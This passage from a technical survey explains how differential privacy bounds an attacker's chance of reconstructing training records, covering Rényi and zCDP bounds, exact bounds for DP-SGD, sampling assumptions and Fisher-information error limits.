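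Gaussian noise never satisfies pure DP, so the odds bound with δ = 0 doesn't apply to DP-SGD. In the one-dimensional comparison that defines μ-GDP, an output x is e^(μx − μ²/2) times as likely under one distribution as under the other. This ratio has no upper limit, although very large values are rare. Rényi DP and zCDP limit an average of the ratio instead of its maximum, so they give a different limit on how much swapping the target's record can change the chance of reconstruction.

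For any event E, any two distributions P and Q, and any order α above 1,

P(E) ≤ (Q(E) · e^(D_α(P‖Q)))^((α−1)/α).

*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls this inequality "probability preservation". It follows from Hölder's inequality. P(E) is the average under Q of the ratio P/Q multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 when E happens and 0 otherwise. Hölder's inequality bounds this average by Q(E)^((α−1)/α) times the 1/α power of the average of (P/Q)^α under Q. By the definition of Rényi divergence, the second factor in this bound equals e^(D_α(P‖Q)·(α−1)/α).

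To apply the inequality to reconstruction, let P describe the target together with a model trained on it, and let Q describe the target together with a model trained on z₀. E is the event that the attack succeeds, so Q(E) is at most κ, as in the basic proof. If the algorithm's Rényi divergence at order α is at most ε_α for all neighbours, then

γ = (κe^(ε_α))^((α−1)/α).

Balle and colleagues proved this bound. As α approaches infinity, Rényi DP becomes pure DP and the exponent approaches 1, so the bound becomes κe^ε.

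The best order α depends on κ. At low orders the exponent is close to 0, which pushes γ towards 1. Raising the order increases the exponent, but it also increases the divergence, which loosens the bound. For example, the earlier training run with 100 full-batch steps and σ = 6.9 has a ρ of about 1.05. For a random nine-digit number, κ is 10⁻⁹, and the bound is 9 × 10⁻⁵ at α = 2 and 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ at α = 4.4. At α = 20 it is above 1 and therefore useless.

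Under ρ-zCDP, the divergence is at most ρα at every order, so a developer can minimise the bound over α with calculus. The best order is α = √(log(1/κ)/ρ), which is above 1 only if ρ is less than log(1/κ). Substituting it gives

γ = exp(−(√log(1/κ) − √ρ)²) for ρ < log(1/κ).

All logarithms here are natural. Hayes and colleagues write the same bound directly for full-batch DP-SGD, with T/(2σ²) in place of ρ.

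The table compares this bound with the basic one for the 100-step run, which is also (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP by the standard conversion.

| κ | Best order α | zCDP bound, ρ = 1.05 | zCDP bound divided by κ | Basic bound, (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 78% | 7.8 | no limit |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 | 1.8% | 176 | 30% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,900 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Part of the gap between the bounds comes from the conversion. Using the exact ε for this run, about 6.8, lowers the basic bound for the licence plate from 30% to 9%. This is still five times the zCDP bound.

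Under pure DP, an attacker's chance of success can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, whether the secret is a coin flip or a nine-digit number. Under zCDP the factor has no fixed limit, as the fourth column shows, because zCDP allows rare outputs that reveal a great deal. These outputs matter most when a blind guess would almost never succeed. If κ is 0.1, the attacker's success has to come mainly from ordinary outputs, which reveal little, but if κ is 10⁻⁹, a one-in-a-million output that reveals the number would improve the attacker's chance a thousandfold. As κ shrinks, the factor keeps growing, but more slowly than κ falls, so γ still tends to zero.

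The zCDP bound is looser than necessary for Gaussian noise. Kaissis and colleagues explain that the chance of reconstruction depends on how well a test can perform at one false-alarm rate, κ, and an averaged divergence doesn't determine that performance. Calculating it directly from the noise gives a smaller γ.

### How quickly the limits weaken

The next table gives the basic and odds bounds under pure DP with a replace-one budget. "No limit" means the formula gives a number above 100%.

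| κ | ε = 1, basic | ε = 1, odds | ε = 8, basic | ε = 8, odds | ε = 20, basic | ε = 20, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no limit | 73% | no limit | 99.97% | no limit | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 23% | no limit | 99.7% | no limit | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.027% | 0.027% | 30% | 23% | no limit | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 49% | 33% |

With the same noise at ε = 8, an attacker could choose correctly between two candidates almost every time but would have at most a three-in-a-million chance of reconstructing a random nine-digit number.

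The basic bound reaches 100%, and so no longer limits reconstruction, when ε reaches log(1/κ), which is about 0.7 for two equally likely candidates, 2.3 for ten, 9.2 for the licence plate and 20.7 for the nine-digit number. The odds bound always stays below 100%, but at the same value of ε it is already about 50% for a small κ. Each further unit of ε multiplies the odds by 2.7, so three more units take the bound to 95%. A developer who wants a margin of safety therefore has to keep ε well below log(1/κ). *A Unified Framework* calculates that ε = 17.8 would keep the advantage for a random nine-digit secret to 5%, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and the advantage defined as (success − κ)/(1 − κ).

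The zCDP bound becomes empty when ρ reaches log(1/κ), which can correspond to a much larger reported ε. For example, ρ = 10 converts to an ε of about 31 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The basic bound for the nine-digit number is empty once ε reaches 20.7, but the zCDP bound still limits the attacker's chance of reconstructing it to 14%. Pure DP with ε = 8, however, implies ρ = 32, which makes the zCDP bound for the same number empty, while the basic bound is three in a million. Converting a guarantee before calculating the bound can make the bound empty, so it's best to start from the form in which the developer proved the guarantee.

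A positive δ matters little when κ is large, but it can make up most of the bound when the secret is hard to guess. With κ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 1, the first term of the basic bound is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Adding δ = 10⁻⁵ multiplies the bound by about 3,700. Lowering ε can't bring the bound below 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the attacker's chance of guessing blind.

This floor can't be ruled out if (ε, δ)-DP is all that anyone knows about the algorithm, since an algorithm that publishes the record with probability δ satisfies the definition. Training with Gaussian noise doesn't publish a record outright in this way. A zCDP guarantee with ρ = 0.021 also converts to an ε of 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but it bounds the chance of reconstructing the nine-digit number at 3.6 × 10⁻⁹. For long random secrets, a developer should use the zCDP bound or choose a δ well below κ.

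The 2020 US Census shows how much the choice of bound can matter in a real release. Its state-level data satisfy DP with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For the same data and noise, Kulynych and colleagues compared three bounds on how much the release could raise an attacker's success rate in inferring an attribute, taking the worst case over κ. A standard analysis based on ε and δ gave more than 99 percentage points, the Rényi bound of Balle and colleagues gave 73, and the trade-off function gave 52.

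### Why a large budget relies on the attacker's uncertainty

DP limits reconstruction. Balle and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any algorithm that prevents exact reconstruction well enough against every attacker of a certain kind must satisfy DP.

These attackers have narrowed the target down to two records, z and z′, and already give z′ a probability of e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or odds of e^ε to 1. A blind guess of z′ is right with that probability, so κ = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This is 73% when ε is 1 and 99.97% when ε is 8.

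If the algorithm satisfies pure DP, no output can reduce the odds in favour of z′ by more than a factor of e^ε, so at worst they fall from e^ε to even. The attacker never has a reason to switch to z, so access to the model doesn't improve the success rate.

For the converse, assume that no attack by such an attacker succeeds with probability above γ, for any pair of records and any D₋. Take any set E of models and consider the attack that guesses z if the model is in E and z′ otherwise. Write P(E) for the probability that training on z produces a model in E, and P′(E) for the probability when training on z′. The attack's success rate is

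[P(E) + e^ε(1 − P′(E))] / (e^ε + 1) ≤ γ.

Rearranging gives

P(E) ≤ e^ε · P′(E) + (e^ε + 1)γ − e^ε.

This is the definition of (ε, δ)-DP under the replace-one convention, with δ = (e^ε + 1)γ − e^ε, or 0 if that is negative. When γ equals the blind success rate, δ is 0 and the algorithm satisfies pure DP. Even a small increase in γ makes the privacy guarantee much weaker. With ε = 1, raising γ from 73.1% to 74% raises δ from 0 to about 0.03, which is far too large for any normal dataset.

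*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) had already proved a related near-equivalence for small budgets. It showed that DP limits how much one person's participation can change an attacker's beliefs, and that a strict enough limit on that change implies DP.

The converse theorem means that a developer who wants to stop every attacker from reconstructing records exactly can't use much less noise than membership protection requires. Some attackers have only two candidates for a record, and for them reconstructing it is the same task as inferring membership. The limit also applies to approximate reconstruction. Balle and colleagues point out that, for an ordinary distance measure, a reconstruction whose error is less than half the distance between two candidates reveals which of them was in the data.

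A large budget therefore protects people only from attackers who are uncertain about the target. Choosing one can still be reasonable. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attaxonomy* that, in many settings, an adversary who knows all but one record and has unlimited other knowledge is far too strong to guide real decisions about privacy. But a developer who assumes a weaker attacker has to justify the value of κ, because at ε = 8 the table's limits range from three in a million to nearly 100% depending on κ alone.

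### The earlier result for local privacy

According to *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), the 2006 paper that proposed DP already connected it to the ratio between a strong adversary's posterior and prior probabilities. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) bounded how far a DP output could improve an attacker's best guess. In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018), Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues introduced the argument that a focus on reconstruction could justify a large ε in machine learning.

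Bhowmick and colleagues studied local DP, in which each person's device adds noise to their data before sending it. This makes accurate learning difficult because each contribution must be noisy enough to hide that person's data. In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of roughly d/min(ε, ε²), where d is the number of dimensions. A large model trained with a small ε may therefore learn nothing useful.

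Their solution was to protect against two kinds of attacker differently. The first is a curious onlooker, such as an employee, who sees updates from individual devices but knows little about the people who own them. The devices add noise with a large ε to protect against this attacker. The second is a powerful outsider who sees the shared model and may know a great deal about someone in the data. The researchers saw essentially no alternative to a small ε for this attacker, so the server adds further noise when it combines the updates. In their experiments, models trained this way performed nearly as well as models trained without privacy, including in cases where training under local DP with a small ε had failed entirely.

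A large ε protects against reconstruction only if the onlooker's κ is small, and Bhowmick and colleagues suggested ways to keep it small. In one example, an onlooker tries to work out which words someone has typed on a phone, and the phone contributes no data until its owner has used at least m different words. If word frequencies follow the usual pattern of natural language, the chance of blindly guessing a sufficiently accurate and complete list falls exponentially with m, so an ε equal to a small constant times m still gives protection. They made a similar argument for high-dimensional data such as images.

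Bhowmick and colleagues' bound is κe^ε, the same as the basic bound with δ = 0, but the guarantee behind it is stronger than ReRo. They require the attacker's chance of success to be at most γ after every possible output, while ReRo limits only the average over outputs. For example, an algorithm might publish the target's record with probability 10⁻⁵ and otherwise reveal nothing. Its γ is at most κ + 10⁻⁵ under ReRo, which can be very small, but it is 1 under the per-output definition, because an attacker who sees the published record is certain of it.

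Pure DP satisfies the stricter definition because it limits the likelihood ratio at every output. The proof of the odds bound also treats each output separately, so the bound holds for the particular model a company releases as well as on average. Balle and colleagues note that Rényi DP can't give this kind of guarantee, which also rules it out for DP-SGD with Gaussian noise. For a model trained with DP-SGD, a γ of 10⁻⁵ could mean that every possible model carries a tiny risk, or that training has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a model that exposes the target completely.

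## Computing the bound for differentially private gradient descent

For a model trained with DP-SGD, a developer can get a tighter limit than κe^ε + δ or the zCDP bound by computing it directly from the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T and the sampling probability q instead of from the privacy budget. Hayes and colleagues introduced this method and an attack that nearly reaches the limit.

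Computing the bound from a single (ε, δ) pair can make it much looser than necessary. For the earlier run of 100 full-batch steps with σ = 6.9, the basic bound from the exact pair, about (6.8, 10⁻⁵), is a straight line in κ. The true limit is a curve that touches this line at κ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ and lies below it everywhere else. For a four-digit licence plate, the basic bound is 9% and the true limit is 1.2%.

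The zCDP bound is loose for a different reason, the averaging in Rényi DP.

### The blow-up function

Let P be the distribution of training outputs when the target's record is in the data, and Q the distribution when it isn't. The blow-up function is

B_κ(P, Q) = max P(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≤ κ.

Here E can be the set of outputs from which an attack would recover the target. Without the target's record in the training data, the output falls in E only by chance, with probability at most κ. The blow-up function gives the maximum probability of an output in E when the data includes the record.

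The blow-up function B_κ(P, Q) is also the highest detection rate a membership test can achieve with a false-alarm rate of κ, so the trade-off function is f(κ) = 1 − B_κ(P, Q).

P and Q depend on the target and on the other records D₋, so a developer can't calculate B for every case. The theorem of Hayes and colleagues needs only one worst-case pair, P* and Q*, that is at least as easy to tell apart as any real pair. Precisely, B_κ(P, Q) must be at most B_κ(P*, Q*) for every κ, every possible target and every D₋. Training is then (η, γ)-reconstruction robust with

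γ = B_κ(P*, Q*).

The proof adds one step to that of the basic bound. An attack may succeed by chance more often on some targets than on others, so each target z has its own blind success rate κ_z. These rates average at most κ over the prior. The attack's real success rate on z is at most B at κ_z, but the developer needs a limit on the average over all targets. Because B is concave in κ, the average of its values is at most its value at the average κ_z. An attacker therefore gains nothing by concentrating on a few targets.

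In DP-SGD, the target adds a vector of length at most C to the sum of gradients, and the noise has standard deviation σC in every direction. Only the noise along the target's gradient helps to hide it, so the worst-case pair reduces to one number per step. After dividing by C, this number has standard deviation σ and a mean of 1 if the target took part or 0 if it didn't. The attacker's problem is no easier than telling T such numbers apart from pure noise.

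### Full-batch training

When every example is used in every training step, all T numbers have mean 1 under P* and mean 0 under Q*. Computing the bound takes three stages.

1. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the sum of the numbers, so the best event E consists of all outputs whose sum exceeds some threshold.
2. Divide the sum by σ√T. The result has variance 1, with mean 0 under Q* and mean √T/σ under P*.
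3. For E to have probability κ under Q*, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(1 − κ), which equals −Φ⁻¹(κ). The probability of exceeding it under P* is

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ).

The quantity √T/σ is the μ of Gaussian DP under the add-or-remove convention. It does not need to be doubled, because the theorem compares training on data that includes the target with training on the same data without it.

When √T/σ = 1, an attacker's chance of picking the right image from a shortlist of ten rises from 10% to at most about 39%, because Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28 and Φ(−1.28 + 1) ≈ 0.39. The chance of guessing the licence plate rises from 0.01% to at most about 0.3%, because Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁴) = −3.72 and Φ(−3.72 + 1) ≈ 0.003. The same training is about (4.4, 10⁻⁵)-DP, for which the basic bound gives a limit of 0.8% for the plate and no limit for the shortlist. When √T/σ = 3, the exact limits are 96% for the shortlist and 24% for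 the plate.

The next table adds the exact bound to the earlier comparison for the 100-step run with σ = 6.9.

| κ | Basic bound, (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP | zCDP bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no limit | 78% | 57% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Hayes and colleagues also compared their method with a bound based on mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the target on average. For a single full-batch step with σ = 1 and ten candidates, the mutual-information bound limits the attacker's chance of success to 63%, or 46% with a more careful calculation, while their method limits it to 39%. The gap is wider with a hundred candidates, where the two versions of the mutual-information bound give 35% and 22%, and their method gives about 9%.

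### Randomly sampled batches

Most training uses small random batches, which hide a record better because the attacker doesn't know when it took part. With a single step, the bound is

γ = (1 − q)κ + qΦ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + 1/σ).

With probability 1 − q, the target isn't in the batch and the attacker has to guess without any information from the gradient. For ten candidates and σ = 0.5, sampling a tenth of the data (q = 0.1) lowers the limit on the attacker's success rate from 76% to 17%.

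When training takes many steps, each example is used in a random subset of them. Under P*, the means of the T numbers form a random string of ones and zeros, in which each entry is 1 with probability q. P* is therefore a mixture of 2^T Gaussians, one for each string. Under Q*, all the means are still 0. The best event no longer has a simple formula, but Hayes and colleagues show how to estimate its probability by Monte Carlo simulation.

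1. Draw N samples from Q*. Each sample is a list of T independent normal numbers w₁, …, w_T with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. For each sample, compute the ratio r of its probability under P* to its probability under Q*. This is the product over all steps of 1 − q + q·e^((w_t − ½)/σ²).
3. Sort the ratios from largest to smallest.
4. Add up the largest κN of them, rounding κN up to a whole number, and divide by N. The result is the estimate of γ.

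The method works because P*(E) equals the average of r under Q*, with r counted as zero outside E. If E must have probability κ under Q*, P*(E) is largest when E contains the samples with the highest values of r.

The estimate has two sources of error. First, the cutoff between the samples that count and those that don't may be slightly off, so that E's true probability is a little above or below κ. The chance that this difference exceeds τ is at most 2e^(−2Nτ²), so with a million samples the difference is below 0.002 with probability 99.9%. Second, the average of the ratios is uncertain. Hayes and colleagues calculate that this error was below 0.01 with the same probability in all their experiments. A cautious developer can allow for both errors by using κ + 0.002 in place of κ and adding 0.01 to the result.

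This margin hardly matters for a shortlist of ten, but it makes the bound too loose for a licence plate, because adding 0.01 raises the attacker's allowed chance of success to at least 1%. The simulation also uses very few of its samples when κ is small. Out of a million, it keeps 100 for the plate and only one for a random nine-digit number. Kaissis and colleagues found that the variance was too high for an accurate estimate in one of their tests, and that simulating training on the scale of ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, needs too much memory.

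### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

To find out how tight the bound is, Hayes and colleagues adapted their gradient attack for an informed adversary with a shortlist of candidates. As before, the attacker subtracts the known records' gradients from each noisy sum. The attacker then computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and scores how closely it lines up with the remainder. After adding up each candidate's scores over all the steps, the attacker picks the one with the highest total.

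The right candidate's gradient lines up with the remainder at every step, while the noise tends to cancel out. If the candidates' gradients point in unrelated directions, wrong candidates score about zero on average. A candidate's total score plays the same role as the sum in the full-batch derivation, which is why the attack can come so close to the bound.

The researchers tested it on an image classifier with 36.5 million parameters, pretrained on other images. They trained only its last layer, on 500 CIFAR-10 images for 100 full-batch steps, and used a shortlist of ten. The table gives the limits from the two formulas at the three privacy budgets they tested, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

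| ε | Exact bound | Older Rényi bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 17% |
| 10 | 76% | 99% |
| 100 | almost 100% | no limit |

The attack's success rate was very close to the exact bound at all three budgets. The Rényi bound was nearly as tight at ε = 1 but trivial at ε = 10 and ε = 100. At ε = 100 the exact bound guarantees no protection either, and the attack shows that reconstruction is a real risk.

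In experiments on MNIST, the attack's success stayed fairly close to the bound for ε below 10 and shortlists of up to about a thousand candidates. The gap widened as ε or the number of candidates grew. Making the network a hundred times larger had almost no effect on the gap.

Clipping had a larger effect. The bound assumes that the target's gradient has the full length C, but clipping leaves shorter gradients unchanged, and the noise hides them more easily. With C = 0.1, clipping shortened every gradient and the attack matched the bound. With C = 1, the average gradient length fell from 0.9 at ε = 1 to 0.5 at ε = 40, and the attack fell further below the bound. Hayes and colleagues conjecture that records with short gradients are safer than the bound implies. However, a developer can't rely on this for every record, since an unusual one may still have a large gradient.

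When batches are sampled, the attack must be changed because most steps contain only noise. With q = 0.02 and 1,000 steps, the target is included in about 20 steps. The improved attack therefore adds up only the 20 highest scores for each candidate. It did far better than the original attack and came fairly close to the bound.

### The same ε can mean different risks

Developers usually report ε and δ and treat two models with the same values as equally private. Hayes and colleagues tested whether such models are equally protected against reconstruction. They fixed the number of steps at 100 and the shortlist at ten, then varied the sampling probability, adjusting the noise to keep (ε, δ) at (4, 10⁻⁵).

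| Sampling probability q | Bound | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 20% | about 15% |
| 0.99 | about 35% | about 32% |

The attack results matter because they show that the risk itself differs, whereas a difference between two upper bounds might only mean that one is looser. With the large batches, an attack succeeded 32% of the time, which is higher than the bound for the small batches. The bounds can differ much more at other settings. At ε = 32 with a hundred candidates, the bound is 40% for q = 0.01 and 100% for q = 0.99.

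Kaissis and colleagues attribute the difference to the experiment matching the runs at only one (ε, δ) pair, when each run satisfies a whole curve of them. The curves differ elsewhere, including at the 10% false-alarm rate that determines the risk for ten candidates. When they repeated the comparison with 10,000 steps, at sampling probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the curves coincided and the difference disappeared. Over so many steps, the combined effect of sampling and noise is approximately Gaussian, so a single pair determines the whole curve.

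Comparing training runs by ε may therefore be safe when the runs are long, but not when they are short. Publishing σ, q and T alongside the privacy budget lets anyone calculate the reconstruction bound.

### Formulas and provable bounds without simulation

For full-batch training, Kaissis and colleagues give the same closed formula as above and extend it to noise that changes between steps, with √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …) in place of √T/σ. They also give one for Laplace noise, another common way to achieve DP. If a single release with Laplace noise satisfies ε-DP, then

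- γ = κe^ε if κ is below e^(−ε)/2
- γ = 1 − e^(−ε)/(4κ) if κ is between e^(−ε)/2 and ½
- γ = 1 − (1 − κ)e^(−ε) if κ is above ½.

The first line is the basic bound, so knowing the exact distribution does not improve it for a hard-to-guess secret under Laplace noise, but does under Gaussian noise.

For sampled batches there is a quick approximation. If T is large and q√T is moderate, the trade-off curve is close to that of Gaussian DP with

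μ̃ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

and the full-batch formula applies with μ̃ in place of √T/σ. With σ = 1, q = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, μ̃ is about 1.3. This gives about 51% for ten candidates and 0.8% for the plate.

The approximation can be poor when T is small. Kaissis and colleagues recommend a more refined version, an Edgeworth series, which takes about 1.5 seconds and matched a slow numerical calculation in their tests. Neither version is guaranteed to give an upper limit. For ImageNet-sized training, the two versions agreed down to κ = 10⁻⁷, but the researchers couldn't check them against the slow calculation because it would have taken weeks. The agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, since the quick approximation is the simplest case of the refined one.

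A developer who needs a guarantee can use the limit of Kulynych and colleagues, 1 − f(κ), with a provable trade-off curve f. Standard privacy software can supply the curve, because it calculates the δ for any ε. In effect, the developer applies the basic bound and the failure bound to every such pair and keeps the smallest result. For the plate with √T/σ = 1, the best pair is about (3.2, 8 × 10⁻⁴), which gives the exact limit of 0.3%, although its δ is too large for a published guarantee. The more conventional pair (4.4, 10⁻⁵) gives 0.8%. With unlimited samples, the simulation would also converge to 0.3%.

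The developer may not know κ, so Kulynych and colleagues also bound the largest possible advantage, defined as the success rate minus κ, over all values of κ. This maximum equals the δ that the software reports for ε = 0. When √T/σ = 1, it is 38 percentage points, which an attacker could gain only if κ is about 31%.

Compared with a Rényi analysis, their method allows about 20% less noise for the same limit on risk. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and required that no attacker gain more than 15 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 70%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 25-point limit, accuracy rose less, from 65% to 68%. Both improvements come solely from calculating the risk more accurately, so the chosen limits still hold.

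The method also helps with ordinary statistics. In a simulated service that adds Laplace noise to its answers, an analyst could ask 15 questions instead of 5 before an attacker with a 10% baseline could gain 20 percentage points.

The general limit can still be loose when the secret has only two possible values. Suppose that 1% of patients have a condition and the attacker knows everything about a patient except whether they have it. Guessing "no" is right 99% of the time. With √T/σ = 1, the general limit is 99.96%, which doesn't rule out an attacker who avoids nearly all the remaining mistakes. Kulynych and colleagues prove a sharper limit for this case by weighting false alarms and misses according to how common the condition is. Their limit is about 99.05%, so the model hardly helps the attacker.

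### The code must sample the way the analysis assumes

All the calculations for sampled batches assume Poisson sampling, in which each example joins each batch independently. Many programs instead shuffle the dataset, split it into batches of equal size and go through them in order. Each example then appears in exactly one batch per epoch, or pass through the data, so its batch memberships are not independent.

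Shuffling is popular for practical reasons. Poisson sampling needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data don't fit in memory, and its batches vary in size, which slows down modern hardware. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had used Poisson sampling for DP training on massive datasets. Developers commonly shuffled but reported the privacy budget for Poisson sampling.

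Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the true guarantees for shuffled batches and Poisson sampling can differ substantially. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the leakage with membership tests. They trained a small network on pictures of clothes, using shuffled batches of 100 and a noise level that would give ε = 1 under Poisson sampling. The tests showed that the real ε was at least 3.46. Increasing ε from 1 to 3.46 raises the basic bound's limit for a licence plate from 0.03% to 0.3%.

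With batches of 1,000, the measured ε was 0.96. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, because such tests only give a lower bound on ε. Across all their experiments, Annamalai and colleagues found leakage of up to four times the claimed ε, mostly with small batches and strong attackers. Some programs shuffle incorrectly, which can make the gap larger. When a program formed the batches first and shuffled only their order, a claimed ε of 0.1 turned out to be at least 1.

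*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) shows that with M shuffled batches per epoch, a noise multiplier σ below 1/√(2 ln M) can't give a trade-off curve close to perfect privacy. For 1,000 batches, the threshold is about 0.27. The result extends to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors. It concerns membership inference, so training with less noise might still prevent the reconstruction of a detailed record.

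In the other direction, van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, prove a guarantee for random allocation, a method similar to shuffling. The program assigns each example independently to one of the M batches, so the batches vary slightly in size. For one epoch with enough noise, they prove that f(κ) is at least 1 − κ − δ, which limits the attacker's chance of reconstruction to κ + δ. With σ = 1, about 1.14 million batches and 11.4 million examples, their formula gives δ = 0.01. The attacker's chance is then at most 11% for a shortlist of ten and 1.01% for the plate, the latter about a hundred times the chance of a blind guess. Their numerical calculations put the true δ about twenty times lower, but they haven't yet proved that value.

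The theorem requires σ to be at least √(3/ln M), which is about 0.66 for M = 1,000 batches. For σ between the two thresholds, neither result determines how much privacy the training provides.

For both shuffling and random allocation, a developer can always use the full-batch formula. Each example takes part in exactly E steps over E epochs. Even an attacker who knows which steps those were learns nothing more about the target from the other steps, so the limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √E/σ), compared with a run in which a blank record with zero gradient replaces the target. An attacker who doesn't know the steps can't do better. For one epoch with σ = 1, the limit is 39% for the shortlist and 0.3% for the plate. The limit for the plate is lower than the 1.01% from random allocation. After ten epochs it rises to 29%, so a developer who wants to train for longer with this much noise needs to implement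 Poisson sampling or find a proof that covers the sampling in the code.

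## Bounding the error when the data are high-dimensional

The bounds so far limit the chance that an attack gets within a chosen distance of the target. For photographs, a developer may prefer to bound the expected size of the error. The strongest bounds on expected error depend on the dimension d, the number of values in a record. A 32 × 32 colour photograph has three colour values for each pixel, so d = 3,072. If an attacker is equally uncertain about all 3,072 values, any reconstruction will be mostly wrong, even with a privacy budget of ρ = 100.

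### The attacker as a statistician

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) treats reconstruction as estimating an unknown quantity from a noisy measurement. The unknown quantity is the target z, which is fixed, and the measurement is the trained model. Noise in training makes the attacker's guess ẑ vary from run to run. The expected squared error of ẑ is its variance plus the square of its bias, which is the difference between the average guess and z.

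The bound assumes (2, ε)-Rényi DP, which means that the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the algorithm's output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets is at most ε. Any ρ-zCDP algorithm satisfies this with ε = 2ρ. The argument is simplest for a single pixel and an unbiased attack, whose guesses average to the pixel's true value, whatever that value is.

1. If the target's pixel changes by Δ, the average guess must also change by Δ.
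2. This change can only come from a change in how likely each model is. Let r be the probability of a model after the change divided by its probability before. Then Δ is the average of (ẑ − z)(r − 1) over models trained on the original target.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Δ² is at most the variance of ẑ times the average of (r − 1)².
4. The average of (r − 1)² equals e^(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the divergence of order 2, so it is at most e^ε − 1.

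The variance is therefore at least Δ²/(e^ε − 1). If the pixel can take any value in a range of width w, there is always room to move it by at least w/2 in one direction, so

expected squared error ≥ w²/(4(e^ε − 1)).

The same limit holds for the error averaged over all the pixels in an image. In one of the paper's examples, the secret is a person's age, between 0 and 100, and ε is 2. Any unbiased guess of the age then has a variance of at least 391, which means a standard deviation of at least about 20 years. At this privacy budget, an attacker could often infer whether the person was in the training data, but the person's age would remain fairly private.

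### Why bias matters

An attacker who always guesses that a person is 50 will be right about every fifty-year-old, however much noise the developer adds. This guess has no variance, and its error for everyone else is entirely bias. To cover such attacks, the general version of the theorem multiplies the variance term by γ² and adds the squared bias, where γ is the slowest rate at which the average guess changes with the true value. For an unbiased attack γ is 1, and for a constant guess it is 0. A developer can't calculate γ or the bias without knowing the attack, so only the unbiased version gives a usable number.

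Real attackers have little reason to be unbiased. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on images can use prior knowledge, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be similar, and that they tested their bounds only for unbiased attackers. Even a biased attack as crude as guessing mid-grey for every pixel can have a smaller error than the formula's minimum. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the squared error of this attack is at most 0.25 per pixel, which is below that minimum whenever ε is less than 0.69.

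Mukherjee and Lokam (2023), in *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning*, object that the formula can exceed the largest possible squared distance between two records. They calculate that this happens for every ε below log(1 + d/4), which is 5.28 for 784-pixel MNIST images. This threshold applies when the records fill a ball, which has the same width in every direction. If each pixel can independently take any value from 0 to 1, as in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, it happens only when ε is below 0.22. In either case, the formula isn't a limit on every attack.

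### Why the bound is usually too low

When ε is large, the formula has the opposite problem. Suppose an algorithm publishes a person's age plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 years. An attacker who takes the published number as the person's age is typically wrong by 20 years. The order-2 budget for this release is (100/20)² = 25, and the formula then gives a standard deviation of less than two hours.

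The formula is so weak here because it compares ages that are far apart. Even a noisy release can distinguish a newborn from a centenarian almost perfectly, so their divergence is large, and the formula puts that divergence in an exponent. Comparing ages only one year apart in step 3 would give a standard deviation of 19.99 years. A Rényi DP guarantee isn't enough to do this, because it gives a single number for the worst pair of records, not the smaller divergence between similar ones.

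Fisher information leakage, the second measure in the paper, is based only on very small changes to the target. Fisher information measures how quickly the probability of each possible model changes as the target changes. For a number published with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, it is 1/s², and the resulting bound on the variance is exactly s². For an image, it is a matrix with one row and one column per pixel. If F is the average of its diagonal entries, an unbiased attack has an average squared error of at least 1/F per pixel.

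For DP-SGD, the developer measures how much the target's clipped gradient changes with each pixel, squares these rates and divides them by the noise variance. The developer sums the results over the training steps and averages over repeated training runs. This takes far more computation than the usual privacy analysis because it requires derivatives of gradients. It also requires smooth versions of the network's activation functions and of the clipping step. The result depends on the contents of each record, so the developer has to keep it secret.

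Guo and colleagues compared the Rényi and Fisher bounds on a classifier that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones with 99.95% accuracy. At its order-2 budget of 1.58, the Rényi formula gives an error of at least 0.065 per pixel. The Fisher bound was above 1 for every training image. An attacker who guesses mid-grey for every pixel never has an error above 0.25, so a bound above 1 can't apply to all attackers.

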